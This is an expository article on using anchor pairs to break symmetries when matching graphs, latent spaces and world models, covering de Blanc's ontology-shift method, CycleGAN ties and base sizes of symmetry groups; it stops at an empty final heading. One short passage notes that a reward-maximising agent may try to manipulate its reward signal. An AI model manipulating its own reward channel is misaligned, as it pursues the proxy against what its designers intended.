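# Anchor points and seed correspondences for breaking symmetry in learned mappings

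## What an anchor is and how it breaks a tie

An anchor is a pair of counterparts, one from each of two systems, that someone supplies before the rest of the matching begins. Matching aims to find which parts of one system correspond to which parts of another. For example, someone might want to know which account on a second social network belongs to the owner of an account on the first, which point inside one trained neural network represents the same photograph as a point inside another, or what in a newer physics corresponds to the atoms of an older one. The usual method is to compare structure, the pattern of relations among the parts, and this is often enough. But several matchings can pass every structural test equally well even though only one pairs the right things. A few anchors may then identify the right matching when further structural comparison can't.

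A mapping is a rule that assigns each element of one system a counterpart in another, and the intended mapping pairs elements that stand for the same thing. *The Phantom Alignment Strength Conjecture* (2021), a paper on matching graphs (sets of points, or vertices, with edges joining some of them), gives an example in which the vertices of both graphs are the same people. Edges in one graph join pairs who exchanged emails, and edges in the other join pairs who communicated through a different medium. The intended mapping matches each person in one graph to the same person in the other, but it may not be the only mapping under which the edges agree.

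The name for a known pair varies with the field. *Tractable Graph Matching via Soft Seeding* (2018) uses the terms "seed nodes, or anchors". *PLANETALIGN* (2025), a software library for matching networks, takes as input a set of anchor pairs (*x*, *y*), with *x* from one network and *y* from the other; if the set is empty, the task is unsupervised. In research comparing neural networks, anchors are pairs of points from two latent spaces, where each point represents an input to a neural network. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) likens these pairs to a "Rosetta Stone", but reports that in many cases the geometry of two latent spaces is enough to align them without anchors. A lopsided shape fits its copy in only one way, so anchors matter when a shape is not lopsided enough for its geometry to settle the match.

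### Two corridors

A corridor of five cells is about the simplest such shape. Number the cells of one corridor 1 to 5 from left to right, and letter the cells of another A to E, also from left to right. Suppose that the only structure available for matching is adjacency: which cells lie next to which. (The puzzle is an invented illustration. It adapts a corridor from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), in which the two models differ in length.)

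There are 120 ways to pair the cells one to one, and nearly all of them break adjacency. Cell 1 has a single neighbour, so its counterpart must have a single neighbour too, which leaves A and E. If 1 goes to A, then 2 has to go to B, 3 to C and so on down the row. If 1 goes to E, the row runs backwards. Two mappings survive:

| Cell in the first corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
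| Identity | A | B | C | D | E |
| Reflection | E | D | C | B | A |

This is a tie, meaning that two mappings fit the structure equally well. It exists because the corridor has a symmetry, a rearrangement that leaves all the structure used for matching unchanged. Graph theorists call this an automorphism. A row of five cells has only two automorphisms, the trivial one that leaves every cell in place and the one that reverses the row.

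The tie matters when something of value depends on which mapping is chosen. Suppose a robot has the goal "stand at the right end", stated for the first corridor, where the right end is cell 5. The identity maps this goal to "stand at E", but the reflection maps it to "stand at A", so the robot walks to the left end even though it is right about which cells are adjacent.

Now add the anchor (5, E). The reflection sends 5 to A, so it contradicts the anchor and drops out. The identity is the only mapping left, and it settles the other four cells as well, although nobody labelled them. The anchor (2, B) would have done the same work. The anchor (3, C) does none, because both mappings already send 3 to C. It is a perfectly correct pair, and the remaining ambiguity, the set of mappings that fit both the structure and every anchor, still has two members. An anchor breaks a tie only at a place where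 the tied mappings disagree, which in the corridor means any cell except the middle one. (Systems with more symmetries may need several anchors.)

The knowledge that 5 goes with E has to come from outside the adjacency data, for instance from someone who has stood in both corridors. The method cannot check it, so if someone mistakenly supplied (5, A), that anchor would remove the identity just as cleanly.

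### When an agent's model changes

The two systems can also be a single agent's old and new models of the world. An ontology here is the set of states, objects and variables that an agent or a person uses to model the world, and an ontology shift occurs when one ontology replaces another. A goal stated in the old terms must then be translated into the new ones.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes programmers who train a system to produce diamond. They label outcomes by counting carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that locates atoms in the system's model. Later the system adopts nuclear physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may then find no carbon, in which case every outcome in the new model gets the same rating and the system's choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon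 atoms exist after all. The intended mapping pairs the old carbon atoms with nuclei of six protons. Soares calls finding this mapping ontology identification and credits de Blanc with introducing the problem.

De Blanc considered avoiding this problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its percepts, which stay the same when the ontology changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it. So the goal should refer to states of the world, and someone has to specify how to translate it into the new ontology.

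### De Blanc's method

The method applies to finite-state models, which have a finite number *n* of hidden states. At each time step, the agent emits a motor symbol (an action), the model moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol with a probability that depends on the current state. For each action *x*, an *n* × *n* matrix *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. A single matrix *A* gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old ontology and 1 marks the new one.

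The agent's goal is a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each old state. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state the value of the old state φ sends it to, written *U* ∘ φ. The map runs from new to old because every state the agent may now find itself in needs a value. φ may also spread a new state over several old ones with probabilities, in which case the new state's value is the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

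De Blanc asks that φ depend only on the structure of the two models and never on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models have identical structure, φ should match them exactly; if they are nearly identical, φ should be nearly an exact match. To put a number on this, de Blanc introduces a second map that runs from old to new, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and chooses the pair that minimises

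Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. It is zero when they agree, and infinite when the stand-in rules out something that does happen. The term with *T*₁ˣ on the left tests a detour: translate a new state into the old model, take action *x* there, translate the result back, and compare it with what the new model predicts directly. The term with *A*₁ on the left compares what the agent should see. The other two terms run the same tests in the opposite direction. (The formula as printed has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply; the version above follows de Blanc's description in words.)

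De Blanc tried the criterion on an agent whose model is a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor distinguishes three situations: left end, right end, neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively it should still go to the right end, or at a stretch to the cell just before it, since the corridor is longer than expected. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search, which improves a guess by small steps until no step helps, from random starting points. It found several local optima. The best result of ten runs was this map:

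| New cell | Old cell, with probability | Worth of the new cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The goal maps to where we would intuitively expect. De Blanc also observes that mapping a state from one model to the other and back nearly restores it. This is true of the four old cells, which return to themselves with probabilities of 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1. It is less accurate for the five new cells, because four cells cannot represent five places distinctly. The middle one returns to itself with probability 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result. The loss is harmless for this goal, because the cells that get mixed up all have equal value.

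The main objection to the method is that, for some goals, *U* ∘ φ may not capture what the designer meant even if the map φ is right. Suppose the old corridor had ten cells, each worth more than the one before, and each cell turns out to be ten smaller ones. If φ sends every small cell to the large cell that contained it, *U* ∘ φ rises only once every ten cells. The last ten cells are all worth the same, so an agent that wanted to get as far along as possible has no reason to go further once it reaches the first of them. A smooth slope would fit the old values just as well on average and seems closer to what the designer meant, but preferring it requires a further principle about which utility functions are reasonable.

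The probabilistic part of φ partly answers this. If the four old cells had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, de Blanc's map would give the five new ones 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, with no flat step. But the criterion doesn't refer to worth. The averaging is a by-product of matching predictions, so it isn't guaranteed in other cases. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models and computationally intractable for large ones. Four years later, Soares still thought that formalising how to rebind value labels to an improved world model would require new ideas.

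### The anchors already in the method

De Blanc's requirement that state labels be irrelevant would not, by itself, distinguish a corridor from its mirror image. The search still mapped the right end to the right end because the paper assumes that the motor and sensor alphabets are fixed properties of the agent's body. Both models use the same symbols, and the criterion compares "left" in one with "left" in the other, and "right end" with "right end". These pairs are given in advance, so they serve as anchors on actions and observations instead of states.

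Either alphabet, sensor readings or actions, is enough to break the tie. With two equal corridors, the reflection translates the new right end into the old left end. The old model then predicts the reading "left end" where the new one gives "right end", so the divergence is infinite. If the sensor reports only "end" or "not an end", the reflection passes the sensor test but fails on movement. An agent at the right end that moves right stays put, whereas the translated prediction has it stepping away from the wall. The tie returns only when neither alphabet distinguishes left from right.

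| Sensor | Action names | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the two ends apart | Shared | Identity |
| Tells the two ends apart | Not shared | Identity |
| Reports only "end" or "not an end" | Shared | Identity |
| Reports only "end" or "not an end" | Not shared | Identity and reflection |

If the action names are not shared, whoever runs the method must also search over ways of pairing the actions, and the reflection can then pair "left" with "right". This follows from de Blanc's formula, though de Blanc did not say so, and it also applies to the corridors of four and five cells. Reversing the order of the new cells in the best map and swapping the two actions exchanges the terms for "left" and "right" and leaves the sensor terms unchanged, so the total is exactly the same. The reversed map, however, gives the left end a worth of 1. Which of the two maps a hill-climbing run reached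 would depend on its random start, and because their scores are equal, choosing the best-scoring run could not determine which map to use, however many runs there were.

Symmetries that exchange actions along with states are common in control problems. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Mirroring the scene and swapping the left and right pushes leaves the dynamics and the reward unchanged. The paper's networks treat mirrored situations as one, which makes them learn faster. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means a right-leg command when the left leg is planted and a left-leg command when the right leg is planted. A method that compares states only under the same action name misses such equivalences, so Rosas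 matches each action to the best counterpart in the other state.

That freedom does no harm in the balancing task, because the reward is symmetric too. The corridor's goal distinguishes one end from the other, but it can't break the tie because it is defined only in the old ontology, and its place in the new one is what the mapping has to determine. De Blanc left open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors are replaced. If the replacement leaves neither a shared action name nor a reading that tells the ends apart, someone who knows both models has to supply a matching pair. One pair is enough, either the old "left" with the new "left" or one end cell with its counterpart.

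## Find the ties that structure leaves open

Ties between two neural networks with hundreds of dimensions are much harder to spot than the match between a corridor and its mirror image. The search for them starts with the scoring rule.

The first step in finding ties is to work out what the fitting objective (the quantity being minimised or maximised) depends on, then list the transformations of one system that leave the objective unchanged. This list may miss some ties, so the next step is to run the fit from many starting points and compare the solutions that score equally well. If they pair the elements differently, there is a tie.

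Studying one of the two systems is enough to make the list. Suppose that *T*₁ and *T*₂ are invertible mappings from one system to the other and that both fit perfectly. Going backwards along *T*₁ and then forwards along *T*₂ gives *S* = *T*₂*T*₁⁻¹, which rearranges the second system and leaves its structure unchanged. Any two tied mappings therefore differ by a symmetry. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2022), in *Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, prove this for linear maps between distributions, and the same argument works for graphs. The list also depends on which mappings the fit is allowed to consider:

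| What the objective compares | Mappings allowed | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Which vertices are joined | Any one-to-one pairing | Automorphisms of the graph |
| How two clouds of points are distributed | Rotations and reflections | Rotations and reflections that preserve the distribution |
| How two clouds of points are distributed | Any continuous invertible map | Every such map that preserves the distribution |

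### Graphs

A common first step for graphs is colour refinement, which starts with all vertices the same colour. Each round gives two vertices of the same colour different colours if their neighbours' colours don't match, and the process stops when a round changes nothing. In the five-cell corridor, the first round separates the two ends, which have one neighbour each, from the three inner cells. The second separates the middle cell from cells 2 and 4, which are each next to an end. The final classes are {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {3}.

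Automorphisms preserve colour, so only vertices of the same colour can be tied, but a shared colour doesn't prove a tie. In the Frucht graph, all 12 vertices have three neighbours, so refinement gives them all the same colour, yet the graph has only the trivial automorphism. To settle such cases, a program gives a single vertex its own colour, refines again, and checks which other vertices could have taken its place. This yields the orbits, the sets of vertices that automorphisms can exchange. Using a vertex that is alone in its orbit as an anchor, such as the corridor's middle cell, breaks no ties.

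### Rotations, reflections and sign flips

Two neural networks may arrange the same inputs similarly in their latent spaces but orient them differently. Researchers commonly align the two spaces with an orthogonal map, which rotates or reflects one space and so preserves distances.

Suppose a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in ten dimensions is centred at zero and has a different variance along each principal axis. An orthogonal map *R* preserves this distribution exactly when *R*Σ*R*ᵀ = Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variances. Because the variances all differ, *R* must send each axis to itself, either unchanged or reversed. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign-flip maps, including the one that flips nothing. They tie exactly because the distribution is symmetric about zero along each axis.

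One anchor can eliminate all but one of these mappings, because comparing the signs of its two points on each axis shows which axes to flip. If one coordinate is zero, flipping that axis doesn't change the anchor, so two mappings remain, or four if two coordinates are zero. A randomly drawn point has no zero coordinates with probability one, but in noisy data a coordinate near zero is almost as unhelpful as a zero.

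If all ten variances are equal, every rotation and reflection fits equally well. One anchor then fixes only a single direction, and the space can still rotate around it, so you need more anchors.

The figure of 1,024 holds only for maps that preserve distances. If the fit may also stretch the axes, there are again infinitely many ties, even when the variances differ. For example, take a two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The map (*x*, *y*) → (2*y*, −*x*/2) swaps the axes, rescales each to the other's spread, and reproduces the original distribution exactly. More generally, one can rescale every axis to unit variance, rotate freely, and scale back. Gulrajani and Hashimoto point out that this rescaling, known as whitening, removes the differences in variance that would otherwise rule out rotations. No other property of a Gaussian can rule them out, because its mean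 and covariance determine it completely. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call this an old problem in factor analysis, which explains data by a few hidden factors whose rotation the data can't determine.

Lopsided data are easier to align because they have fewer symmetries. Gulrajani and Hashimoto prove that the identity is a distribution's only orthogonal symmetry if its second-moment matrix (the covariance matrix, when the mean is zero) has distinct eigenvalues and the distribution is asymmetric along each eigenvector. For general linear maps, they give a similar condition on third moments, which measure skew.

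### Translation between unpaired datasets

A neural network can also learn nonlinear mappings. CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns from two unpaired collections of photographs to turn horses into zebras. One network, *G*, translates horses into zebras, and another, *F*, translates zebras into horses. Each collection also has a discriminator, a network trained to tell real pictures from translated ones, which penalises translations that don't match the collection's distribution. A cycle loss penalises any difference between a picture and the result of translating it there and back.

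Neither kind of loss depends on which zebra goes with which horse. Suppose *G* and *F* achieve zero loss, and let φ be an invertible map that rearranges the horse pictures without changing their distribution. Replace *G* with *G* ∘ φ and *F* with φ⁻¹ ∘ *F*. The rearranged horses have the same distribution as before, so their translations still match the zebras. The round trip starting from a horse is φ⁻¹ ∘ *F* ∘ *G* ∘ φ, which cancels, as does the other round trip, so the total loss is still zero. *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (Galanti, Wolf and Benaim, 2017) gives the example of a network that translates handbags into shoes. It could turn striped bags into checkerboard shoes and checkerboard bags into striped ones, and still satisfy both constraints.

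In *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) prove the converse. Any two zero-loss solutions differ by exactly one such φ, so there are as many solutions as the data have distribution-preserving rearrangements. They also trained a CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into itself. The network tended to permute the digits, for instance turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, instead of finding the natural solution of leaving every image unchanged.

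In *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, Shrestha and Fu (2024) prove that every distribution whose density is continuous and positive on a simply connected domain (roughly, one without holes) has a continuous rearrangement, other than the identity, that leaves the distribution unchanged. In one dimension, one such rearrangement sends each value to the value of opposite rank, so the 10th percentile goes to the 90th and the median stays put. For a Gaussian with mean μ, this is the reflection *x* → 2μ − *x*. For a skewed distribution, the map has to stretch some parts of the line and compress others, but it still reproduces the distribution exactly, so skew rules out a tie only when the fit forbids stretching.

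Galanti and colleagues, however, expect such maps to be rare in natural data. The two claims are compatible because Shrestha and Fu count every continuous map, while Galanti and colleagues count only those that a small network can compute. They consider two line segments with points spread evenly along each. Infinitely many maps match the distributions, but the only ones that a network with one hidden layer of two units can represent are the identity and the reflection. They suggest that the intended mapping is usually among the simplest that fit, and that unpaired translation works because researchers choose networks barely large enough for the task. Simplicity doesn't distinguish the identity from the reflection, though, and these are the same two maps that tied in the corridor. MNIST is also a partial counterexample, since no map is simpler than leaving the images alone. But the network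 in that experiment had no skip connections, which would have made copying easy, and Moriakov and colleagues suspect that architecture strongly influences which solution a network learns.

Extra information can reduce the ties. Shrestha and Fu match several subsets separately, such as dark-haired people in photographs with dark-haired people in cartoons. This helps because no single reflection preserves two bell curves with different means. The method requires a label for every image, and the subsets must differ in enough ways. For example, two round Gaussian clouds in ten dimensions are both unchanged by any rotation about the line through their centres.

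Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, replace the labels with an assumption about the mapping: for each input coordinate, there is a group of output coordinates whose only shared influence is that input. Among the maps that match the distributions, they choose the one with the fewest influences. Under a further technical condition, this leaves a finite number of tied maps, which differ by exchanging coordinates or reversing their ranks. A randomly drawn anchor exposes any exchange with probability one, and any reversal too, because a reversal leaves only the median in place. Real data satisfy the assumptions only roughly, and they report that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results on images of 128 × 128 pixels.

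### Near-ties

In an exact tie, no amount of data favours the intended mapping. In a near-tie, the wrong mapping fits slightly worse, but sampling noise can make it appear to fit better. Suppose two of the ten variances in the Gaussian example are 1.00 and 1.01, and a fit compares the variances along matched axes in two separate samples of 1,000 points. Swapping these two axes scores better whenever the two variances fall in a different order in the two samples, which happens about 49 percent of the time. With 360,000 points in each sample, it happens about 0.3 percent of the time.

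Moriakov and colleagues found a near-tie in medical images. They trained a CycleGAN to translate between two types of brain MRI scan, then flipped its outputs left to right. Brains are nearly symmetric, and the loss rose only from 0.83 to 1.01. But in one direction of translation, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely an output matches the correct scan, fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels. That drop is equivalent to a roughly sevenfold increase in squared error.

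They also trained versions with an identity loss, which penalises a network for changing an image that already belongs to its target collection. This widened the gap (0.46 against 2.31 at one setting), but accuracy barely improved. The identity loss also makes sense only if the two collections are similar enough to compare pixel by pixel. When they differ greatly, its weight has to be small, and near-ties can return. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN for critical tasks, such as medical imaging, that involve very different kinds of image.

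### Comparing repeated fits

If repeated fits give different mappings with clearly different losses, some of the runs probably stopped at poor local optima. Different mappings with equal losses indicate a tie, or a near-tie that more data might resolve. Agreement between runs doesn't rule out a tie, because an algorithm may return the same one of several tied solutions every time.

Gulrajani and Hashimoto remove this bias by randomising the data. They whiten and split a dataset, apply a random rotation or reflection to one part, fit a map from an untouched part to the transformed one, and then undo the random transformation. The results are always close to the identity if the data have no linear symmetry, and scatter if they do. With this test, they certified at 95 percent confidence that MNIST has no linear symmetry beyond a small margin of error. A CycleGAN permuted the digits of the same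 dataset, so whether MNIST has ties depends on how flexible the mapping is. If the mapping is unrestricted, a fit requires only the right number of elements, which was the mathematician Max Newman's objection to purely structural descriptions of the world.

Another approach is to search for disagreement deliberately. Benaim, Galanti and Wolf (2017), in *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation*, train a second network to match the target distribution while differing as much as possible from the first. The first mapping's error is at most its largest disagreement with any mapping that matches the target distribution, plus the distance from the intended mapping to the nearest one that matches. The method can also be applied to a single image to identify doubtful translations. However, training may miss the largest disagreement, and nobody can measure the distance from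 the intended mapping without knowing some correct pairs.

### Alignment without anchors

Experiments on real networks suggest that exact ties are often absent when the allowed mappings are restricted. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* places the points of both networks on a sphere and looks for the rotation or reflection that brings the two clouds closest together. The score counts nearby pairs of points, using a broad definition of "nearby" at first and a narrower one later. To test a map, the researchers join the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another and measure the accuracy of the combined network. They compared the best-scoring of 50 restarts with a fit that used all 1,024 sample images as anchors:

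| Images | Accuracy with 1,024 anchors | Accuracy with none |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.79% | 96.55% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 73.48% | 72.80% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | 34.51% | 31.20% |

Many individual runs failed. At the broad setting the clouds lose their detail and have many approximate symmetries, so a run can settle on a wrong rotation and stay there as the setting narrows. On CIFAR-10, the highest scores at a narrow setting went with high accuracy, so the wrong rotations were not true ties and restarting could find a good map. The method is still sensitive to small changes in its settings, and it often needs anchors for word embeddings and for CLIP, a model trained on images and text.

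Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, align models that turn passages of text into vectors. Their method, vec2vec, combines CycleGAN's losses with others, including one that preserves the similarities between pairs of vectors. They trained it on a million passages from each model, with none in common. The correct counterpart of a translated vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates in 82 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the pair of models. Six of the twenty pairings are weak evidence, because both models were built on BERT and copying the vectors unchanged already scored 99 or 100 percent. In the other fourteen, copying scored zero.

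The results depended heavily on the training. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several random initialisations for each pair. In one pairing that normally scored 91 percent, removing the similarity loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators on the shared representation reduced accuracy to zero. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened because ties had appeared or because training had failed. Cutting one model's data to 10,000 vectors reduced accuracy to 1 percent, although 50,000 were enough for 81 percent.

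One translator scored 84 percent on text like its training data but 1 percent on medical records. Translation to and from CLIP was also much weaker, and average similarity was a misleading measure of it. From CLIP to one text model, translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to their targets (1 would be a perfect match), but the correct target was almost never the closest candidate.

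## Count the anchors an exact structure needs

A list of ties also shows how many anchors it takes to break them. Suppose two systems have exactly the same structure, so symmetry is the only obstacle to matching them. Let *T* be the intended mapping and *G* the group of symmetries of the first system. Every other mapping that fits has the form *T* ∘ *g*, which rearranges the first system by some symmetry *g* in *G* and then applies *T*. An anchor at element *s* records *T*(*s*), and *T* ∘ *g* agrees with it only if *g* leaves *s* in place. The anchors therefore single out *T* when no symmetry except the identity leaves every anchored element in place. Noisy data usually require more anchors.

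A set of elements with this property is called a base of the group. Charles Sims introduced the term in the 1960s for computing with permutation groups, according to Bailey and Cameron's *Base size, metric dimension and other invariants of groups and graphs*. Graph theorists later reinvented the idea under other names. Boutin called it a determining set in *Identifying Graph Automorphisms Using Determining Sets* (2006), and Erwin and Harary called it a fixing set in *Destroying automorphisms by fixing nodes* (2006).

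### Bounds from the number of symmetries

Let *n* be the number of elements, |*G*| the number of symmetries and *b* the size of the smallest base. If two symmetries *g* and *h* agree on a base, then applying *h* and undoing *g* fixes every element of the base, so *g* and *h* are the same. A symmetry is therefore determined by where it sends the *b* elements of the smallest base. Each of these elements has at most *n* possible destinations, so |*G*| ≤ *n*ᵇ.

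For a bound in the other direction, add the elements of a smallest base one at a time. Some remaining symmetry must move each new element, since otherwise the base could do without it. The symmetries that leave the new element in place form a smaller group inside the previous one, and the size of a subgroup always divides the size of the group. Each element therefore at least halves the number of remaining symmetries, so |*G*| ≥ 2ᵇ. Taking logarithms gives

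log |*G*| / log *n* ≤ *b* ≤ log₂ |*G*|.

The halving argument works for any sequence of anchors, as long as each is placed on an element that some remaining symmetry moves. So log₂ |*G*| anchors are enough, even without searching for the smallest base. More precisely, each anchor divides the number of remaining mappings by the size of its element's orbit under the remaining symmetries.

Systems with equally many symmetries can need very different numbers of anchors. A ring of 1,024 cells, each with an arrow to the next, has 1,024 rotations, and a single anchor determines which one applies. Ten distinguishable machines, each with two identical ports, also have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 symmetries, because each machine's ports can be swapped independently. They need ten anchors, since an anchor at one machine doesn't help with the others. For these *n* = 20 ports, the lower bound is only 3. Boutin improves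 it by replacing *n* with the size of the largest orbit, which is 2 here, and this raises the bound to 10.

### Paths, cycles, cubes and bare sets

| Structure | Elements | Symmetries | Range given by the bounds | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of five cells | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring of six cells, without arrows | 6 | 12 | 2–3 | 2 |
| Corners of a cube | 8 | 48 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Ten elements with no relations | 10 | 3,628,800 | 7–21 | 9 |

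The ring has six rotations and six reflections. An anchor at one cell rules out all of these except the identity and the reflection whose axis runs through that cell. A second anchor completes the base by ruling out that reflection, unless it is placed at the opposite cell, which lies on the same axis.

Each corner of the cube has a three-bit label, such as 000 or 110, with one bit for each axis. An anchor at 000 leaves six symmetries, the permutations of the axes. These can send a corner to at most three places, so a second anchor leaves at least two symmetries. Two anchors are therefore too few, although the lower bound allows them. Corners 000, 100 and 010 form a base.

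The same argument works in *d* dimensions. Once the all-zero corner is an anchor, two axes can still be swapped if every other anchor has equal bits on them. With *k* more anchors, each axis has a string of *k* bits, one from each anchor. All *d* strings must differ, so 2ᵏ must be at least *d*. The smallest base therefore has 1 + ⌈log₂ *d*⌉ corners (the brackets mean rounding up), or 11 for a 1,000-dimensional cube.

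The number of anchors needed also depends on which points are available. A single point inside the ordinary cube, at (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) from its centre, breaks all the symmetries because its coordinates differ in size and none is zero. Corners are poor anchors because many symmetries leave each one in place.

If a structure has no relations, any two elements without anchors can be swapped, so *n* elements need *n* − 1 anchors. *Fixing Numbers of Graphs and Groups* (2018) shows that the only graphs that need this many are those with every possible edge and those with none. Almost all graphs have no symmetry except the identity, so they need no anchors.

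Kenneth Blaha proved in 1992 that finding the smallest base is NP-hard in general. Removing redundant anchors until every remaining one is necessary may not find it. *Determining sets, resolving sets, and the exchange property* (Boutin, 2008) gives the example of a graph whose vertices are the three-element subsets of {1, …, 7}, with an edge between any two subsets that don't overlap. One base has four vertices, none of which can be dropped, but another has only three. In trees, which are connected graphs without cycles, removing redundant anchors always gives a smallest base, because all bases without redundant vertices have the same size.

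Labels shared by several elements can also break symmetries. Suppose a ring has six cells numbered in order, with cells 1, 2 and 4 black and the rest white. The gaps between black cells are 1, 2 and 3, so no rotation or reflection preserves the colours, and two colours are enough. However, every cell needs a label, whereas anchors require information about only two cells. *On Fixing and Distinguishing Numbers of Trees* (Buchanan, Dankelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two labels can break all the symmetries of a tree with *n* ≥ 3 vertices, then 4*n*/11 anchors are enough.

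### Distances to landmarks

A base determines the mapping, but a program still has to compute where the other elements go. One simple method is to describe each vertex by its distances to a few landmarks, counting the edges on the shortest path. A set of landmarks is a resolving set if no two vertices have the same list of distances, and the size of the smallest resolving set is the graph's metric dimension. Slater and, independently, Harary and Melter introduced the idea to graph theory in the 1970s, though Bailey (2013) notes that it goes back at least to the 1950s for general metric spaces. The uses of resolving sets include finding the source of something that spreads through a network (Tillquist, Frongillo and Lladser, *Getting the Lay of the Land in Discrete Space*, 2023).

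Every resolving set is a base. A symmetry preserves distances, so if it leaves all the landmarks in place, each vertex and its image have the same distances to the landmarks and must therefore be the same vertex.

The converse is false. For example, a graph of ten corridors, of lengths 1 to 10, joined to a central room needs no anchors, because the different lengths rule out every symmetry except the identity. But nine of the corridors need a landmark. If two corridors had none, their first cells would be equally far from every landmark, because both are one step from the room. A cell's list of distances to landmarks doesn't include the length of its corridor, so it can't separate the two cells.

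| Graph | Anchors to break every symmetry | Landmarks to identify every vertex by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten corridors of different lengths | 0 | 9 |
| Ring of 100 cells, all joined to a hub | 2 | 40 |
| Eight-dimensional cube | 4 | 6 |
| Typical random graph with a million vertices | 0 | At least 20 |

The hub puts any two cells of the ring within two steps of each other. A landmark on the ring therefore separates only itself and its two neighbours from the rest, and the hub is useless as a landmark because it is equally far from every cell. A random graph whose pairs of vertices are joined with a fixed probability nearly always has no two vertices more than two steps apart. Every other vertex is then one or two steps from each landmark, so *k* landmarks give at most 2ᵏ different lists of distances, which is where the figure of 20 comes from.

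Relations among the unlabelled elements can close this gap. *Bases for structures and permutation groups* (Cameron, 2010) gives an example with 13 points, which can be numbered 0 to 12 around a ring, with each point joined to those 1, 3 and 4 places away in either direction. Points 0 and 1 form a base. Only points 3, 9 and 12 are joined to 0 but not to 1, and of these only 12 is joined to the other two, which identifies it. The same step starting from 12 and 0 identifies 11, and repeating it identifies the rest of the ring. With distances alone, even three landmarks would be too few, because they give at most eight different lists of distances for the other ten points.

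Cameron points out that, for any finite structure, a base identifies every element by some logical formula, but the formula may be complicated. Methods that describe points in a neural network only by their similarity to anchors don't use relations among the other points, so they may need more anchors than a base contains.

### Points in continuous space

The logarithmic bounds don't help when a space has infinitely many symmetries, but linear algebra gives the number of anchors needed. A linear map of *d*-dimensional space is determined by its values at *d* linearly independent vectors, because every other vector is a linear combination of these and the map preserves linear combinations.

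An affine map, which may also shift the origin, needs *d* + 1 anchors *p*₀, …, *p*_d that are affinely independent, meaning they do not all lie in one flat subspace of lower dimension. Every point *x* is then a weighted sum Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ for exactly one set of weights that add up to one (some may be negative). An affine map preserves such sums, so *T*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*T*(*p*ᵢ), and the anchors determine the whole map.

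Every isometry (distance-preserving map) is affine, so *d* + 1 such points are enough here too. In three-dimensional space, one anchor leaves every rotation about that point possible, and two leave every rotation about the line through them. Three anchors that are not on one line leave only the identity and the reflection in their plane. A fourth anchor outside that plane rules out the reflection.

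| Mappings allowed in *d* dimensions | Anchors needed | Mappings left with one anchor fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *d* | Infinitely many |
| Affine | *d* + 1 | Infinitely many |
| Rotations and reflections about a fixed centre | *d* | Two |
| All isometries | *d* + 1 | Two |
| Isometries that cannot produce a mirror image | *d* | Infinitely many |

These counts assume that the anchors are independent and that the mapping doesn't have to satisfy any other condition. If the mapping must also match the data's distribution, it may need fewer anchors. A rotation or reflection in ten dimensions normally needs ten anchors, but for the Gaussian whose ten variances all differ, one is almost always enough.

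In *d*-dimensional Euclidean space, distances to *d* + 1 affinely independent landmarks identify every point, because subtracting one squared-distance equation from each of the others leaves *d* independent linear equations for the point's *d* coordinates. With only *d* landmarks, a point and its reflection across the hyperplane through them have the same distance to each landmark.

### Any class of candidate mappings

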